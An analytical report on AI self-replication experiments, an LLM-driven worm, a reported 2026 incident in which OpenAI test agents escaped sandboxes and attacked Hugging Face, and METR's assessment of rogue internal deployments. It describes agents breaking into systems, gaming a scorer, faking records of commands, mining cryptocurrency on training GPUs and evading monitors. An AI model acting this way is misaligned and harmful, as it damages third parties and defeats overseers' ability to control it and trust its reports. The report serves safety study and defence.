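Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 1,000 runs in which an agent had to break into a machine before it could copy anything there. AISI's RepliBench had scored such steps separately, but Palisade's agents had to complete them all in one run.

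Most runs used two containers on a GPU server, one holding the agent and the other holding a web application with a single planted weakness. The researchers told the agent which machine to attack and what to install there. The agent had to find the weakness, take control of the machine, move the files and start the model. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

The Qwen models could copy the weights they were running on. Claude and GPT are hosted models, so agents based on them had no access to their own weights. The researchers gave those agents the files of Qwen3.5-122B to install instead.

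| Model controlling the agent | Weights it installed | Total runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
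| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |

The 81% figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is how often it installed Qwen's weights on the target. Opus itself kept running on its provider's servers throughout, and the experiment didn't test whether it could get its own weights out. The result does suggest that a hosted model could set up an open-weight model somewhere else and leave it to carry on the task.

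Only the Qwen models copied themselves. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 runs on a single A100, and Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9 of 47 runs on two H100s. The smaller model's higher success rate may be due to chance, since each model had fewer than 50 runs, or to the different harnesses they used.

These figures exclude runs where the model refused. If refusals count as failures, Qwen3.5-122B's success rate falls from 19% to 7%. Excluding refusals makes sense for measuring what a model can do. It also makes sense for open-weight models because, as Air and colleagues note, further training can remove their tendency to refuse.

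Getting into the target was often easier than installing the model, partly because the targets were poorly secured. Claude Opus 4.5 took full control of the machine in all 37 runs that it didn't refuse, but only six of them ended with a working copy. Qwen3.5-122B took control in 30 of its 47 runs, but half of those failed at the next step, when it was supposed to start a second agent to do the copying. The installation problems may not last long, since Opus 4.6 came out only nine months after Opus 4, which succeeded in 6% of runs.

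In a minority of successful runs, the agent downloaded Qwen's weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine. Nobody had suggested this, and Opus 4.6 did it most often. Downloading the weights weakens Jamieson O'Reilly's objection about noisy transfers, because nothing large has to leave the first machine.

The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. In the container tests with Qwen3.5-122B, they had a successful copy attack a new target with a different weakness. Leaving out refusals, this worked in 9% of runs, and the next step worked in 6%. An agent with only one try at each of the three steps would complete them all about once in 900 attempts.

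Qwen3.6-27B completed such a chain outside the containers. The researchers rented four machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started the agent on the first with a single instruction. It broke into the second machine and installed a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the copy on the third did the same to the fourth. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, or about 54 minutes for each new machine. The researchers then stopped the experiment. They had set up every machine with a suitable GPU and a planted weakness, and each copy could find the next target by a name the researchers had assigned. They describe one completed chain, which isn't enough to estimate how often such chains would succeed.

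### A worm that shares its GPUs

A computer worm is a program that spreads from machine to machine without human help. Ordinary worms come with a fixed set of attacks, so people can stop them by fixing the flaws those attacks use. The June 2026 paper *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, mostly at the University of Toronto) presents a worm that uses a language model to work out a new attack for each machine.

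Their worm used an open-weight model from 2025, quantized to fit on one 80 GB GPU. They released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smart devices, and left it alone for seven days each time. On average, the worm identified the weakness in 31.3 machines, took full control of 23.1 and started a copy of itself on 20.4. It took about five days to reach half the network.

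Over the 15 runs, the worm's agents made 954 attempts, but took control in only 346 of them and started a new copy in 306. When one copy failed against a machine, another could try again later with a different plan. The agents often had the right idea but wrote faulty code, which Guan and colleagues expect to happen less as small models improve.

The harness looked up facts about software flaws and added them to the small model's context, which made up for some of what the model didn't know. The agents succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts to take control of three machines whose flaws became public only after the model's training had ended. Text files can therefore replace some of the memory that a larger model would need for this kind of task.

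The figure of 20.4 machines includes some that ran no copy of the model, since only five of the 33 machines were meant to have GPUs. On the others, the worm installed only its harness, which sent prompts to machines that could run the model. This let the worm spread to devices that could never have held the weights.

In the main experiment, the worm didn't have to obtain any GPUs. The researchers had 30 GPUs for all 15 runs, so they put them in a shared pool outside the test network. The pool represented machines the worm was assumed to have captured earlier. Each run could have about ten requests in progress at a time, which is a generous start for a worm meant to find its own hardware.

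Guan and colleagues tested the missing step separately. They gave the agent full control of a machine with a real GPU and asked it to install the model and start a copy of the worm that used it. The agent succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts, compared with 30 of 32 when it only had to copy the harness and the copy could use a model running elsewhere.

The paper argues that the worm has no single point of failure because its copies can switch to another GPU machine if one goes down. This would be true of a worm that had captured several such machines. In the main runs, however, every request travelled back through the chain of copies to the machine where the worm had started, so disconnecting that machine would have left all the copies without a model. Even a worm with its own GPUs would stop if defenders found and disconnected all of them. In a network like this one, they would need to find five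 machines instead of 33.

The researchers also gave their agent more help than Palisade did. They wrote tools for packaging the worm and launching it on a new machine, because the model made too many mistakes when it wrote that code itself. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what people could build with a small model than of what a model could do on its own initiative.

### How many suitable machines are there?

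Both teams made their targets much easier to attack than most real ones. Every target had at least one planted weakness, and none had active defences. Palisade's web applications also contained login details for the machine itself, which real applications rarely do. On a real network, the agent would have to find the few vulnerable machines among many well-protected ones while people and software looked for signs of a break-in.

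The target machine also needs a suitable GPU if the agent wants to run a model on it, and only a small share of servers reachable from the internet have one. Air and colleagues think that finding GPU servers that are both reachable and vulnerable is "likely the primary bottleneck" for self-replication outside the laboratory, but they didn't test whether an agent could find such servers.

Guan and colleagues estimate that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs over four years, most with at least 80 GB of memory. They base the shipment figure on about $472 billion of revenue and prices of roughly $25,000 to $40,000 per chip. Those numbers imply 12 to 19 million chips, so the estimate is rough and perhaps a little high. More seriously, the number of chips sold doesn't measure how many an attacker could reach. Large cloud and AI companies own many of them and guard them much better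 than an ordinary office guards its servers.

Criminals do take over large numbers of ordinary servers. Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* reports a recent example. But some cryptocurrencies can be mined on almost any processor, so mining malware can use nearly every machine it infects. Fewer machines can run a language model, and the number shrinks as the model gets larger.

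Qwen3.6-27B needs only one 80 GB GPU. K3 wouldn't fit on a server with eight of those GPUs, even at 2 bits per weight. To run K3, an agent would have to find several such servers linked together, or one server with eight B300s, that were vulnerable and not closely watched.

The owner of a compromised machine is probably already using its GPUs. Programs that serve AI models usually reserve most of a GPU's memory, so an intruder would often have to stop the owner's work to make room for its own. A company is likely to notice when work stops on an expensive server.

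Palisade's researchers are less confident that anyone would notice in time. Their agents needed 30 to 60 minutes to make each copy, and the researchers cite a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant that put the median time to detect an intruder at ten days. That median covers all kinds of break-ins, including quiet ones by spies, and a model that keeps several GPUs busy is easier to spot than a spy reading email, but an hour is still very little time for a human security team to respond.

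Fast copying would help only until suitable targets ran out. If each copy made another every hour and none failed, one copy would become nearly 17 million within a day, about as many as all the data-centre GPUs in Guan and colleagues' estimate. A real worm would run out of vulnerable GPU servers long before that.

Small models might not need GPU servers. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, Anthropic, 2026) examines cheap internet-connected devices such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes, which are common and often badly secured. A model with 9 billion parameters got inference running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. Copies on these devices would be hard to shut down because no central machine controls them, but the number of copies might take days to double.

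Zhou and Freeman found that models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do them all in order. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, could complete the whole process in their tests. These tests were simplified, with some security steps removed, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). If small models kept improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expected them to reach the same level by the end of 2026. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic警告：小型AI模型数月内或实现自我复制，能推理、难关停* (2026) that Anthropic had not yet seen a fully rogue replicator.

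A TV box can't run a model as large as K3, but it can run a harness, as most of the machines in the Toronto network did. The harness can send requests to a frontier model that has never left its developer's servers.

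## Can a model act outside its sandbox while its weights stay put?

Yes, and it happened in July 2026. Agents based on OpenAI's models got out of their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, the models ran at OpenAI the whole time. Hardware requirements don't prevent this kind of escape (a breakout) because the developer already supplies the chips and electricity the model needs.

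### How a breakout works

The model itself runs outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out a model's actions, such as editing a presentation. In a breakout, those actions affect other machines, and only text and fairly small files have to cross the sandbox's boundary.

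Limits on outgoing data are a good defence against the theft of weights, but they hardly restrict a model that acts outside its sandbox by sending commands. A limit that would make Kimi K3's weights take nine months to transfer would let a 1,000-character command through in a sixtieth of a second. The limit also has to let commands through, because they are the model's normal output.

### Why the agents left their test

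OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on August 26. The company had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model of similar scale on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each task gives an agent software with a known weakness to exploit, and the agent proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block risky hacking because it wanted to measure the models' full ability.

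OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, which caused trouble when a task had no solution. The tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, and some of these may be impossible. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but agents could install software through Artifactory, a package store on OpenAI's own network. Artifactory could reach the internet, so agents that were stuck looked for ways to make it fetch other things.

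Agents had been misusing Artifactory since the spring. In May, during training, an agent that needed a missing file left a note there asking other agents to upload it. Others found notes like this and added their own, turning the package store into a message board. Staff investigating an alert on June 27 discovered the board, but the people on call advised that the test didn't have to stop. On July 4, the agents' heavy use crashed Artifactory. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the board, and resumed testing on July 7. The managers handling the crash didn't know about the board or what it meant. By the end of July 8, agents were back on the internet and had built a new board.

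Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the new message board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. By July 13, about 1,200 of them had used the board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the attacking agents ran on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

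In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. METR found that they had mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had already worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also check how they had got the flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make this check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

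METR's explanation is based on the agents' own written reasoning, which makes it more convincing than a guess from the outside. But many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read them. They warn that Sol made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about.

No human told the agents to attack anyone. According to METR, the instructions allowed each agent to use only the weakness named in its task, though Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to join, but METR counted 533 agents as already active on the board, and over 90% of them soon took part.

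### What the agents reached

On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the board. Over the next three days, the agents used the credentials and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to get deeper into the company's systems. They ran commands on 41 of its servers, took full control of at least one machine, and gained administrator-level access to a cluster. They also downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and messaging platform. They went from running code on one server to controlling parts of several clusters in under 13 hours.

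Agents also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on other services. They relayed traffic through one, stored files in another, and only read data from the other two. *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026) reported another target in September.

### What ran at OpenAI and what ran elsewhere

Everything OpenAI says the agents left on outside machines was ordinary software or data. On Hugging Face's servers, a small script kept checking for new commands, ran them and uploaded the results. A hijacked application on Modal, a cloud company, passed on requests. An account at a storage service that OpenAI doesn't name held stolen credentials and attack files. The agents also copied a private 731 MB file from Hugging Face. A model with a trillion parameters would take up 500 GB at 4 bits per parameter, nearly 700 times the size of that file.

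None of this software could plan an attack. The script could run commands on a Hugging Face server, but each command had to come from an agent, which relied on the model at OpenAI to write it. If OpenAI had stopped inference, the script would have kept checking for new commands without receiving any.

METR's data show that activity against Hugging Face fell sharply after a large share of the agents' runs ended at the same time, around the start of July 12. These included the runs of all the attack's main coordinators. METR doesn't know why the runs ended, and it thinks activity fell partly because the agents weren't finding anything useful about the scorer.

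Stopping the agents doesn't undo what they have set up. Some had built tripwires, small programs that sent information to the message board after the agent had submitted its task and stopped running. The files agents leave behind can also help whoever finds them. On July 19, agents based on a different research model found a key and some code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to create a new administrator credential. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the second model came from the same family as Astra, which was OpenAI's next planned release at the time. OpenAI's staff later had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disable 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages.

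If a model breaks out of its sandbox but its weights stay put, the developer can stop every agent at once by cutting off inference, even without knowing which outside machines they have reached. A copy running elsewhere would be much harder to stop. When Palisade's agent spread through rented machines in four countries, each machine had its own copy of the weights and its own GPU. Switching off the first would have left the other three running, and someone would have had to find each one and get its owner or hosting company to act.

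But a breakout can also give agents far more computing power than an escaped copy is likely to get. Hyperstack's cluster of 32 H100s could handle up to 49 requests to K3 at a time. If 500 agents sent requests at once, they would need 11 such clusters, or 352 GPUs, which would cost about $23,000 a day to rent at October's prices. They might need fewer, since agents spend part of their time waiting for commands to finish, but long contexts would raise the number. The agents at OpenAI didn't have to find or pay for the hardware they used.

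### How long it took to stop them

Hugging Face stopped the attack on its systems before OpenAI knew about it. It did so two days after detecting the intrusion, with help from a Chinese open-weight model, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. METR's transcripts also show the agents losing access on July 13. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

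OpenAI discovered its role only because agents were also attacking OpenAI. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory's credentials. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the meantime, agents had taken full control of a machine in OpenAI's cloud and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. On July 20, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the break-in, which helped connect the two cases.

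The shutdown then took ten days:

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July 19 | Began stopping the active ExploitGym runs |
| July 20 | Blocked ExploitGym completely and cut the sandboxes' outgoing network access |
| By July 23 | Reported that it had shut down all work using this family of research models, and locked down their weights |
| July 25 | Stopped all training and inference for the main research model and models derived from it |
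| July 29 | Shut down one more version from the same family, which it had found after the first shutdown |

OpenAI doesn't link the version it found last to the attack, and says it had little traffic. Even so, a company-wide search didn't find it for several days. The company can switch off every copy only if it knows where they are all running, and a copy that someone or something had deliberately hidden among OpenAI's legitimate work would have been harder to find.

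Better monitoring could have made the response much faster. OpenAI already had programs that read its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it didn't run them on these tests. OpenAI says its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the monitoring would catch a different incident.

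### Did any weights leave OpenAI?

Neither OpenAI's technical report nor the accompanying blog post says whether the agents reached or copied any model's weights. According to the report, OpenAI afterwards moved the saved versions of the research models to restricted storage, removed the copies from where researchers had kept them, and began changing their encryption keys.

These steps don't settle the question, because a company would probably take them whether it had found signs of theft or simply wanted to keep a dangerous model out of use. OpenAI also says the incident didn't affect customer data or how its products worked, but this doesn't cover the weights of an unreleased research model.

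The outside investigation can't settle it either, because METR and OpenAI had agreed that the extent of the security breach was outside its scope. It also covered only the period up to July 13, six days before agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

There are good reasons to doubt that any weights left. The machine that agents took full control of on July 19 was hosting Artifactory, not running the model, and it belonged to a cluster that supported the virtual computers used as sandboxes. As Buck Shlegeris has argued, companies almost always keep inference on separate servers, so the agents would still have had to break into one of those or into the place where OpenAI stores its weights. They would also have needed a reason to do so. The agents METR studied were preoccupied with the ExploitGym scorer, and a copy of their own weights wouldn't have helped them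 fool it.

However, OpenAI hasn't said what all of the 956 secrets could unlock, and it had already failed for a week to notice its agents attacking another company. The agents had also learned to falsify some records of their own actions. METR found 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which an agent had pretended to run one command while running another. All the examples were obvious, small-scale tests. METR saw no agent delete its past actions from a transcript, though it couldn't rule out that agents did so after July 13. Evidence about the weights would therefore have to come from records that the agents couldn't change.

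Soon after the first disclosure, AI executives called for details of how the attack had happened, and OpenAI promised a technical report (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details so that others in the industry could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

A more specific demand on LessWrong was that the company prove, after this breakout and every future one, that no copy of the model was running elsewhere. Critics replied that there was no particular reason to ask, since nothing pointed to a theft of weights. Supporters argued that the burden of proof should fall on the company, as it does in other safety-critical industries, where companies must prove that their systems are safe.

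The supporters have the better argument, because the demand would be fairly easy to meet. OpenAI could have an outside firm check who accessed the stored weights and how much data left the servers that held them. The security company CrowdStrike has already helped validate the main findings of OpenAI's investigation, but OpenAI hasn't said whether the weights were part of that work. The public record shows that a breakout took place. It contains no evidence of self-exfiltration but doesn't rule it out.

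### How OpenAI plans to stop the next breakout

After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. The company had also added controls to keep risky work off the internet.

Agents in a breakout depend on the developer's chips for every command, so a fast shutdown is a strong defence. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. According to the technical report, OpenAI is also developing tools to find and halt tests across the whole company, and a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds to an alert. A pause within 30 minutes would have been a big improvement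 on July 19, when the agents read the 956 secrets more than two and a half hours after the first alert. But agents can do a lot in 30 minutes. On July 11, they posted working credentials on the message board just 26 minutes after first looking at a Hugging Face server's secrets.

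## Could a model run without permission on its developer's own hardware?

A model could probably run without permission on its developer's own hardware, on a small scale and for a short time. METR studied AI agents inside four leading companies in early 2026 and concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue internal deployment, meaning a set of agents running inside the company without human knowledge or permission. METR did not think the agents could have kept a large one going once the company was looking for it.

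The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face don't quite fit this description, because OpenAI had started them itself and knew they were running.

### Why the hardware argument works in reverse

If suitable machines are scarce and mostly belong to a few companies, the best place for a rogue model to run is on its developer's own hardware. The developer has already bought and connected the chips, and many of them have the model's weights loaded. The weights don't have to leave the building, so limits on outgoing data wouldn't stop the model from running there.

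An agent inside the company might get extra inference from servers that are already running the model. It would need permission to use those servers, but not access to the weights. Starting a separate copy on other GPUs would also require access to the weights file. In 80,000 Hours' video *Landmark new METR report* (2026), Rob Wiblin says that Anthropic and OpenAI both require two people to approve access to the weights. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, but Wiblin didn't know whether it was in force in May 2026. As far as he knew, Meta and xAI had no such rule.

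Buck Shlegeris set out the idea in a Redwood Research post in June 2024. He defined a rogue deployment as running a model without the safety measures the company applies everywhere else, whether in its own data centre or on someone else's servers. His definition is broader than METR's because it includes deployments started by people. An employee might run the model secretly for personal gain, or skip the safety steps out of laziness. Hackers who broke in but couldn't get the weights out could run the model in place and use it remotely, gaining most of the benefits of stealing it.

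Shlegeris worried about these deployments because starting one takes much less work than causing a catastrophe. Unless an AI is vastly more capable than people, it would need a great many actions to gain dangerous amounts of power, and the company's monitoring could catch it at each one. But an agent that already has access to the weights and some GPUs might need only a few actions to start a copy that nothing monitors.

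Shlegeris thought a rogue deployment could start with very little hardware, such as part of the 100 GPU-hours that a company had set aside for a training job. The full 100 GPU-hours would run Kimi K3 on eight GPUs for twelve and a half hours, long enough for a single agent to produce about five million tokens at 111 tokens a second. He also suggested that ten GPUs for one hour would allow thousands of actions in a row, which the agent could use to look for a more lasting foothold. That seems too high for a single agent, which would take only about 180 actions in that hour at the pace of a typical DeepSWE task.

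He expected rogue internal deployments to be harder to prevent than the theft of weights, but easier to shut down. He was optimistic about preventing theft with simple measures such as limiting uploads. If a rogue copy runs in the company's own data centre, the company knows where the building is and can switch everything off, though at great expense. In a later comment on his post, Buck Shlegeris wrote that companies trying to reduce the risk from their own internal agents should probably think more about rogue internal deployments than about self-exfiltration.

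The severity of the problem depends on what access agents need for their work. An agent that does research directly on the weights already has most of the access it would need to run an unauthorised copy. An agent that edits code on a separate machine, with no access to the weights or the GPUs, would first have to break into the systems that hold them.

### What METR found at four AI companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, provides the most detailed public evidence. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the models' unedited written reasoning. The companies also supplied confidential information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI development was progressing. The assessment covers February 16 to March 16. METR wrote a private report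 for each company and then a public one about all four.

METR asked whether agents had the means to start a rogue deployment, a motive to try, and an opportunity to succeed despite the company's safeguards.

The agents were very good at some of the necessary work. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that they could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as their progress was easy to check. According to 80,000 Hours, METR found that agents could obtain roughly as much computing power as the employee they worked for, set it up to run more agents, and hide this from casual oversight.

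The amount of hardware an agent could get with an employee's permissions would vary a lot between employees. At Anthropic, where METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks looking for weaknesses, an agent might have got enough unmonitored hardware to run about one copy of a frontier model. An agent outside the company would have to earn or steal about $2,100 a day to rent enough hardware to run one copy of K3, but an agent inside could get it through the employee's permissions.

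Agents were much worse at staying hidden. They made obvious mistakes when trying to conceal their actions, and METR found them weak at strategic judgement and at predicting an opponent's moves. Rein compiled 32 strategies for getting past Anthropic's monitoring, half of which worked. The best internal models did little better than chance at identifying the ones that worked. A test of 32 items should have revealed a strong ability to do this, though it could have missed a modest one.

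METR's evidence of a motive comes mostly from agents cheating. Companies train agents to finish difficult tasks and often limit the agents' computing power, so an agent might take more to finish its task. 80,000 Hours describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to use a particular older model through an account it had been given. The account had run out of credit, so Opus found a free AI model online and used that instead. On one very hard programming task, it tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts.

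An agent that takes extra computing power to finish a task may have no use for it afterwards. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken an egregious action to gain long-term power. Its evidence that agents would take resources in small, temporary ways is therefore much stronger than its evidence that they would plan to take over a data centre.

The agents had opportunities because employees commonly let them use the employees' own permissions, which can include starting jobs in the cloud. Monitoring was uneven, although it had caught many real cases of harmful behaviour. It worked partly because the most advanced models still had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, and another program could read that reasoning. Rein thought that a misaligned Claude could get away with a single rogue action at Anthropic, but that the company would catch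 it within days, or weeks at most, if it tried anything substantial. He thought it might have planted some weaknesses to exploit later by then, but he expected staff to find and reverse most of them.

METR concluded that internal agents "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust. The agents couldn't have hidden a deployment of significant size from an active investigation, or kept it running through a high-priority effort to shut it down. 80,000 Hours makes a stronger claim in its summary, dropping the word "plausibly" and saying that models now have all three. METR inferred what agents could have done from tests and company information, and did not report finding a rogue deployment in progress.

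### How independent was the assessment?

The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR considered this a clear improvement on earlier arrangements. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made small changes in response to their comments. They could redact or anonymise any confidential information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledges that the report omits some interesting supporting details without a note.

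Until a company approved the use of its confidential information, it could also have withdrawn without the public finding out. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company started the process and left.

METR says that its need for good relations with the companies affected the project's design and some of its decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. One reader commented under the summary that an evaluator depends on this relationship more than a company depends on being evaluated.

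These compromises probably made the report more favorable to the companies, so they give little reason to doubt its finding that small rogue deployments were plausible. They are a bigger concern for the reassuring half of the conclusion, because METR had to rely partly on the companies' own descriptions of their safeguards, though METR stands by both halves.

### Have agents diverted a developer's chips?

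At least one model has done so, according to its developers. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by an Alibaba-affiliated team, describes the training of an agent called ROME by reinforcement learning. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to probe the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

The team first suspected a misconfigured network or an outside hacker, but the violations recurred at irregular times in different training runs. When the researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records, they found that the suspicious traffic always coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. According to the logs, the agent itself had started the actions responsible. It had used some of the team's GPU capacity to mine cryptocurrency, and in another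 instance it had opened a remote-access connection to an outside address. Neither action was requested in its tasks or necessary to complete them.

ROME scored only 24.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, so an agent can apparently misuse its developer's hardware even when it is much less capable than frontier models.

The paper's account of the incident doesn't include how many GPUs the agent used, how long the mining lasted or whether it earned anything. The team calls the behaviour an instrumental side effect of training, meaning that the agent did it as a step towards something else, but doesn't show what that was. The account also doesn't mention any copying of weights or unauthorised copy of the model. The case is therefore good evidence that agents can divert chips, but not an example of a rogue deployment.

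The first warning came from network traffic. According to the paper, the team's training measurements hadn't revealed the problem. Mining software normally has to communicate with the outside world, but a rogue copy that stayed and worked inside the company might never set off the same alarm.

OpenAI described a milder case in July 2026, involving machines without GPUs. After something it had been using disappeared, an internal agent started exploring its user's other machines. It also tried to get into other employees' machines, but failed. OpenAI rated this low severity. OpenAI's new monitoring system missed the behaviour when staff replayed the session, but the limits on the agent's permissions still worked. The case fits METR's finding that an agent could get roughly what its user could.

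### What limits a rogue internal deployment

AI companies have good commercial reasons to track their GPUs. Software normally assigns the chips to jobs and records which account started each job. A rogue deployment would therefore have to go unnoticed in billing records and cloud logs, and also evade the programs that monitor agents.

These records are much more useful for catching large deployments than small ones. Eight GPUs are less than a tenth of a percent of a 10,000-GPU cluster, so nobody would notice them in the total. The job would still appear in the records under somebody's account, but it might look like that person's ordinary work unless someone asked what it was for. A deployment that used 1,000 GPUs, a tenth of the cluster, would be much harder to explain.

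A large deployment would also take up GPUs that researchers compete for, and someone whose job is waiting for chips has a reason to find out who is using them. *Let It Flow* explains that GPUs can sit mostly idle during reinforcement learning, because most of the agent's attempts finish quickly while a few run for a long time. But the paper's team built software that moves those GPUs to another stage of training, which leaves less spare capacity that a model could use without slowing down someone's work.

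An agent has a much harder time staying hidden once a company suspects something. Investigators can compare its transcripts with command histories, cloud records and credential use, and a single inconsistency may expose it. But these checks only happen if someone decides to investigate. At OpenAI, staff came across the agents' secret message board in June and let the test continue.

The company also needs a quick way to stop a job. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output, including training, testing and data processing. OpenAI says it can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job.

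According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), the monitoring system stops a job by sending its ID to Control Room. When the job next requests inference, the software running the model checks whether it still has permission and refuses the request. This can take up to 35 seconds because permissions are cached, a delay OpenAI is trying to eliminate. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests that depend on it, so an agent couldn't keep running just by disabling Control Room.

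At K3's single-user speed, an agent could produce about 3,900 more tokens in 35 seconds. That is enough for some further commands, but very little compared with what it could do before anyone decided to stop it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said in August that the company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. If the alert took 30 minutes, and staff then used all of the 30 minutes they have to rule out a false alarm, the agent could produce about 400,000 tokens in that hour. Control Room can shorten this delay because the monitoring system can pause a job by itself when the risk is high enough.

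Monitoring also uses chips, and OpenAI estimated in August that its monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference being checked. On that estimate, monitoring 10,000 GPUs' worth of inference would take another 2,000 GPUs. In 2024, Shlegeris had been unsure how expensive it would be to monitor internal agents carefully enough to prevent rogue deployments. OpenAI's figure gives an idea of the computing power involved, but doesn't show whether this much monitoring is enough. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reported in October that METR had found several new vulnerabilities in the system during a pilot test.

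A central halt system can only stop the jobs connected to it. By November, Control Room covered all of OpenAI's research on frontier models, and the company was still extending it to other research. The version that OpenAI missed in its July shutdown shows why complete coverage matters.

If a company can't tell which jobs are safe, it can stop whole categories of them. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused frontier-model inference in its research clusters for all runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. OpenAI says its new security requirements came with "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company could do the same on a vague suspicion, though it might hesitate to accept that much disruption.

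### Has METR repeated the assessment?

METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026 but had not published a second Frontier Risk Report by early December. Its later reviews of Anthropic are narrower. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of that report and called their own review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it made no redactions.

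METR had much better access for a review it published in November. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low. But the review covered AI speeding up AI research, so it doesn't update METR's findings on how well a rogue deployment could hide or survive a shutdown.

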